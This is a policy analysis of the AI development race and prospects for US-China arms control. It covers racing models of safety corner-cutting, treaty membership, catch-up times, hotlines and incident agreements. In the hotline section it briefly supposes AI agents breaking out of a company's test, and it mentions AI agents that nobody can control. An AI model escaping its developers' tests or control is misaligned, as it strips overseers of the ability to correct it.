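| Contestants | Number | How an agreement could reach them |
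|---|---|---|
| States with over a tenth of the computing power in the sample | 2 | By negotiation |
| Companies named above that develop leading models | 9 | Through American and Chinese law |
| Countries with an AGI project in 2020 | 37 | By limiting their chips or persuading them to join |
| Users of open-weight models | Unknown | Only before a developer publishes the model |

### The race to the precipice

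*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to show why the number of contestants might matter. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

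Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an *e* of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an *e* of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is low, teams differ little in ability, so cutting corners is a good way to win.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

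*s* = μ ÷ (*en*).

Doubling the number of teams halves the level of safety, unless safety is already at its maximum. The benefit of cutting corners does not shrink as teams join, but each team is less likely to be the winner whose carelessness causes a disaster, so it worries less about causing one.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x* ÷ (*en* − *e* + 1), so weaker teams take more risks. If everyone knows every team's capability, the leader chooses *s* = Δ ÷ *e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team, so it can be careful only if the second team is far behind. In all three cases *s* cannot exceed 1. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster when *e* is 0.5.

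| Teams | μ = 1, no knowledge | μ = 1, own capability known | μ = 1, all known | μ = 4, no knowledge | μ = 4, own capability known | μ = 4, all known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% | 0% | 3% | 17% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% | 0% | 4% | 27% |
| 10 | 80% | 83% | 82% | 20% | 34% | 44% |

When μ is 1, every additional team makes disaster more likely. When μ is 4 and teams know only their own capability, a third team makes the race slightly safer. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to be the best of three than the best of two. But with ten teams the danger is much greater, because each team has so many rivals that even fairly strong teams take risks.

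Information also increases the danger. Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability and, at a μ of 4, least safe when everyone can see how close the race is. This seems to weaken the case for the openness that arms control requires, though companies that publish their models' test scores can hardly stay ignorant of one another's capability.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge and reducing the hostility between them (*e*). The two measures can be equally effective. In their model, with five teams, a μ of 1, an *e* of 1 and full information, the chance of disaster is 83 percent. Merging the five teams into two lowers it to 67 percent, and so does halving *e* while keeping all five. A government could order its own companies to merge, but reducing the hostility between Washington and Beijing would take diplomacy.

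### What later models changed

The teams in Armstrong's model choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to one another, so the model leaves out reciprocity. Later models relax this and other assumptions. *To regulate or not* (2019) spreads the race over many rounds. Teams that follow safety procedures spend resources on them and move at speed 1, while teams that skip them move faster. If the race takes 100 rounds at speed 1, a team moving at 1.5 finishes after 67. But only the team that skips safety procedures bears the risk, so this model fits ordinary accidents better than a disaster that harms everyone.

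*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total is split among more companies, more of it goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. Above a certain number of competitors, companies race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore think consolidation could help in some circumstances. Their result supports Armstrong's claim about the number of teams without assuming that the teams are hostile.

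Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study whether rivals can restrain each other without a government. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances steadily at a fraction *g* of the maximum speed. They risk a shared disaster only when the better AI is ahead of safety research. Suppose α is the rate at which a company's profits grow with its own progress and β the rate at which they shrink with its rival's. Starting level with safety research, both do at least as well by keeping pace with it as by racing if

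λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β),

where λ is the effective yearly risk of disaster from racing. With an α of 0.3, a β of 0.2 and a *g* of 0.5, they are better off pacing once racing carries a risk above 5 percent a year. If safety research moved at 0.8 of the maximum speed, a risk above 2 percent would be enough.

They may still race, because at intermediate levels of risk both racing and pacing can be stable, and each company does what it expects the other to do. Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. If *g* is 0.5 and a company can hide its work for six months, it can race in secret and gain a lead worth three months of full-speed development before its rival responds.

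Openness is dangerous in Armstrong's model but useful in Fudenberg and Koh's because the rivals learn different things. Armstrong's teams learn how close the race is, which tells them how much safety they must give up to win. Fudenberg and Koh's companies see whether a rival has sped up and can respond. An agreement would therefore benefit most from inspections that show whether each party has kept to the limit but reveal little about how good its unreleased models are. Checking the size of training runs would come closer to this than testing the models jointly.

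The earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that a company that stops cannot restart. If everyone sees a stop immediately, no company continues past the point where it would prefer to stop even if its rivals had frozen their technology. Fudenberg and Koh note that this argument extends to any number of companies. Each stops because it knows the others will see it and do the same, until the last one has no reason to continue alone. A larger number of parties is therefore not a problem in itself, provided each can watch all the others.

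Trust is harder to establish among many companies than between two. Fudenberg and Koh also model two companies that each suspect the other will never stop, whatever the danger. With enough suspicion, both race until disaster strikes. If each rival independently has a 5 percent chance of being this reckless, a company with one rival can be 95 percent confident that it faces no such opponent, but a company with nine rivals can be only 63 percent confident. A reckless rival matters only if it has the chips to keep up.

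Two other studies examine the motives to race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that an agreement should address laggards as well as leaders. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries that either pause or accept a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. The result depends partly on how much the winner gains, which the model varies from nothing to everything. All these papers rely on assumed payoffs, so they cannot show how many companies are too many.

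### Who should join first

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, argues in Mint that the United States and China must deal with each other directly because they are the only AI superpowers. MIRI's draft treaty also starts from a coalition led by the two countries. The coalition would admit other countries and track the world's advanced chips. Others would prefer a wider agreement from the start, and in July 2025 China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation open to all countries. A third group doubts either approach can work, because private companies build the technology and published models spread it everywhere.

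One test of these positions is how quickly a party outside the agreement could catch up. Suppose the members stop training more powerful models. To match the best existing model, a holdout with a tenth of the computing power used to train it would have to get more chips or wait for better training methods. The table uses Ho and colleagues' central estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months.

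| Holdout's computing power compared with what the best model needed | Time to catch up with no new chips | Time if it doubles its chips every year |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 8 months | 5 months |
| A tenth | 27 months | 16 months |
| A hundredth | 53 months | 32 months |
| A thousandth | 80 months | 48 months |

These times are rough estimates. Catching up could take longer, because training methods might improve more slowly if the leading companies stopped working on them, and small developers seem to benefit less from the improvements. But a holdout that starts from a published model could catch up much faster.

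Any limit on the most powerful models would have to bind both the United States and China, because a pause by either alone would fail this test. After an American pause, Chinese companies would catch up in about four months, if the lag of the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, is a guide. Even if Trump is right that the United States leads by a year or more, China would soon be ahead. A Chinese pause would fail even more clearly, because the United States already leads.

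As far as most other countries are concerned, the table supports starting with an agreement between the two leaders. A state with a hundredth of the necessary computing power would need more than four years to catch up if it could get no more chips, and less than three if it could double its supply every year. The two leaders could use that time to bring in other states by offering chips to those that joined and refusing them to the rest. The superpowers recruited members to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in a similar way.

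But more than two governments control the chip supply. Most of the best chips come from factories in Taiwan, which depend on Dutch machines and Japanese materials, and much of the memory comes from South Korea. An agreement that relied on denying chips to holdouts would need these suppliers from the beginning, so in practice it would have to bind closer to six parties than two. The suppliers might cooperate readily, since several already help enforce American export controls, but each would give up sales for a deal that two larger powers had negotiated.

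China would have to help with enforcement as its own chips improved. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US treasury secretary thinks that China is probably many years behind, but that it is ordering few of the American chips it is allowed to buy because it wants to make its own. If China could supply countries excluded by Washington, it would have a veto over the whole scheme. By helping, China would also be joining chip controls that the United States currently uses against it. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Commerce Department moved in November to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad.

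A wider treaty would spare two powers from having to impose their terms on everyone else, and it would cover countries before they became dangerous. The catch-up test suggests that this benefit is small in the first few years and grows later. The difficulties come early. The United States and China took more than a year to agree on one sentence about nuclear weapons, Sullivan recalls, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. Sixty countries have endorsed a declaration on the responsible military use of AI, according to *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability*, but it is not binding and China has not endorsed it. So far, broad membership has been easiest to get for commitments that require little of their members.

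### Companies and published models

Private companies make an agreement harder to negotiate, but they don't have to be parties to it. If the American government agreed to a limit and Congress made it law, it would apply to both Anthropic and OpenAI. The law would have to cover every leading company, because a company left out could overtake the others within months. It would also have to withstand lobbying by these companies. Bessent has already accused laboratories of warning of a 10 percent risk of catastrophe while seeking protection from liability, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*.

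Some company leaders say they would welcome restraint. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. Fudenberg and Koh report that Amodei called for slower development in September, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him. Critics suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the profits of the leading companies.

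The White House Accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face no legal penalty. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies a racing model to the accord and divides a company's reasons for racing into impatience, disregard for the risk it imposes on others, and the wish to beat its rivals. The accord might weaken American companies' wish to beat one another, but their Chinese competitors did not sign it.

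Private development may help with some agreements. Perry World House points out that commercial standards and testing practices are already partly public, so governments can refer to them more easily than to classified programmes. It also argues that armed forces take years to absorb new AI, so rules on military use have more time to work than the pace of new models implies.

Published models are a more serious problem. If a company publishes a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, no later treaty can recall it. With a four-month lag, governments would have about that long, on average, between seeing a dangerous ability in a leading model and finding it in one that anyone can download. So an agreement to keep existing abilities from spreading would probably come too late.

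An agreement not to build more powerful models is less exposed to this problem. Users of published weights can adapt a model and let it work for longer on each problem, but most of them have too few chips to train a much better one. If the United States and China stopped both training and publishing stronger models, new open-weight models would have to come from developers elsewhere, who have far less computing power. Diffusion is therefore a better reason to act before a dangerous model exists than to think that no limit can work. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called the idea of a safety treaty "fanciful", a claim that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes and disputes. Whether a treaty is feasible depends not only on technology but also, to a large extent, on what the two leading governments are willing to do.

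### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Lawfare reports that Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to open a government dialogue on AI. Officials met in Geneva the following year without significant results. In November 2024 the two presidents issued a joint statement on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", though neither government gave up anything it was known to want. Sullivan, who was then in office, writes that progress was not certain, because China is generally suspicious of American proposals to reduce risk and because talks with the United States on the subject would set China apart from Russia. He considers the statement significant because it showed that the two countries could manage AI risks together while competing for the lead.

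The next agreement came in September 2026. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, spent 12 hours preparing it in New York before Xi visited Washington. The White House then announced the incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Bessent wanted the two sides to work out procedures for AI agents that nobody can control and for non-state groups that use AI to obtain cyber or biological weapons.

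Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue and the channel. Trump said that Xi seemed to like the name "super intelligence", but the ministry said only that it respected the American wording. In a speech on 10 November, reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent described the dialogue as established but said the two countries were still setting up the channel.

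At Shenzhen later that month, Trump and Xi reached the understanding on military AI described earlier. The public knows of it only from Bessent, who told CNBC about it on 20 November. According to the American broadcaster VOA, no written statement from the talks mentions it. The two leaders put their views on nuclear war in writing, however, in the joint declaration with Putin quoted in News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

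Bessent's own account leaves the meaning unclear. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but he also said in the same interview that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first would apply to a drone choosing a target, but the second might allow that drone to act alone once a person had ordered the attack. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, whom VOA interviewed, wants clear limits on which decisions people must make, because commanders under pressure may simply follow a machine's recommendation. The Chinese army uses AI partly to make decisions faster than its enemies, he says, so a strict rule would make that harder.

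### Hotlines and incidents at sea

The scholar Erica Lonergan argues in a November 2026 article for War on the Rocks that the September measures are confidence-building measures. They do not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and they have no means of verification or enforcement. A promise to talk and to report accidents does not limit what a state may develop, produce or use, so it does not meet the definition of arms control in *Arms control for artificial intelligence* (2023).

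The Shenzhen understanding comes closer because it is about use. But it has no text or definition, so neither government could show that the other had broken it. At most, each side learns what the other claims to consider acceptable, as it would from a confidence-building measure.

| Agreement | What it does | Written terms | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 hotline | Lets leaders communicate in a crisis | Yes | None needed |
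| 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement | Sets rules for ships and aircraft that meet | Yes | Crews' reports and regular meetings |
| 1972 SALT I interim agreement | Limits missile launchers | Yes | Satellites |
| September 2026 AI channel | Lets governments report incidents | Only brief announcements | None |
| November 2026 understanding | Keeps humans in military decisions | No | None |

The hotline was useful despite its modest terms. Washington used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to keep Moscow from misreading American actions. In 1987 the superpowers added risk reduction centres for routine messages, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election, though such a channel cannot make the other side comply.

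A hotline between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents would work only as well as the rules that make companies report them promptly to their own governments. The American and Soviet leaders who set up a hotline in 1963 commanded the forces that might start a war by mistake. When AI agents break out of a company's test, however, the company may know before its government does, and may take days to understand what happened.

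After American and Soviet warships had harassed each other at sea, the Incidents at Sea Agreement required crews to keep their distance and not simulate attacks, but it didn't limit the size of either navy. The superpowers signed it a day before SALT I, so they were pursuing limits on conduct and limits on weapons at the same time. Crewless weapons have exposed a gap in the Incidents at Sea Agreement. In 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone and flew across its path, which War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* says would have been a violation if the drone had had a crew. Some researchers have proposed an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" on the same model.

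In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren prefer to build on existing maritime talks between the American and Chinese armed forces. They recommend regular meetings with a narrow agenda, shared definitions of AI incidents and routine exchanges of information. Such arrangements can be fragile. Beijing cancelled a round of the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Lonergan notes that Russia similarly stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement in 2023.

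Confidence-building measures mostly avoid the problem of how many parties must join. An AI hotline between Washington and Beijing works just as well if Britain or India has none, because neither government on the line has given up a weapon that an outsider could use against it. Governments can therefore start with one pair and add others later. But because a hotline limits neither side's weapons, its success is little evidence that the two could keep a limit on AI while a third power ignored it.

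### Objections to slowing down

Trump's main objection is that the United States is winning. CBS News reports that after the September summit he said he did not want to share the technology with China, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and called AI "almost completely good", though he added that it needed watching. But he also told Fox News that both he and Xi wanted regulations. Bessent argues that the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

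*Against racing to AGI* answers that wanting to deny a rival a decisive advantage is as good a reason to cooperate as to race, since an agreement that holds would stop both countries from gaining one. This is a fair reply to the fear of losing, but it doesn't address governments that expect to win and value their lead for other reasons. It also depends on compliance checks that do not yet exist, and Trump's refusal to "open it up" would make those checks difficult even if he accepted a limit.

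In public, Beijing is more favourable to cooperation but does not offer to slow down. China's latest five-year plan calls for the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, with AI at its centre. In a 2023 initiative on AI governance, the Chinese government objected to countries using technological monopolies and coercive measures to obstruct AI development elsewhere. It would probably object to a ceiling enforced through American control of chips on the same grounds. A freeze at present levels would also make China's second place permanent, much as Baruch's plan would have left the Soviet Union without a bomb.
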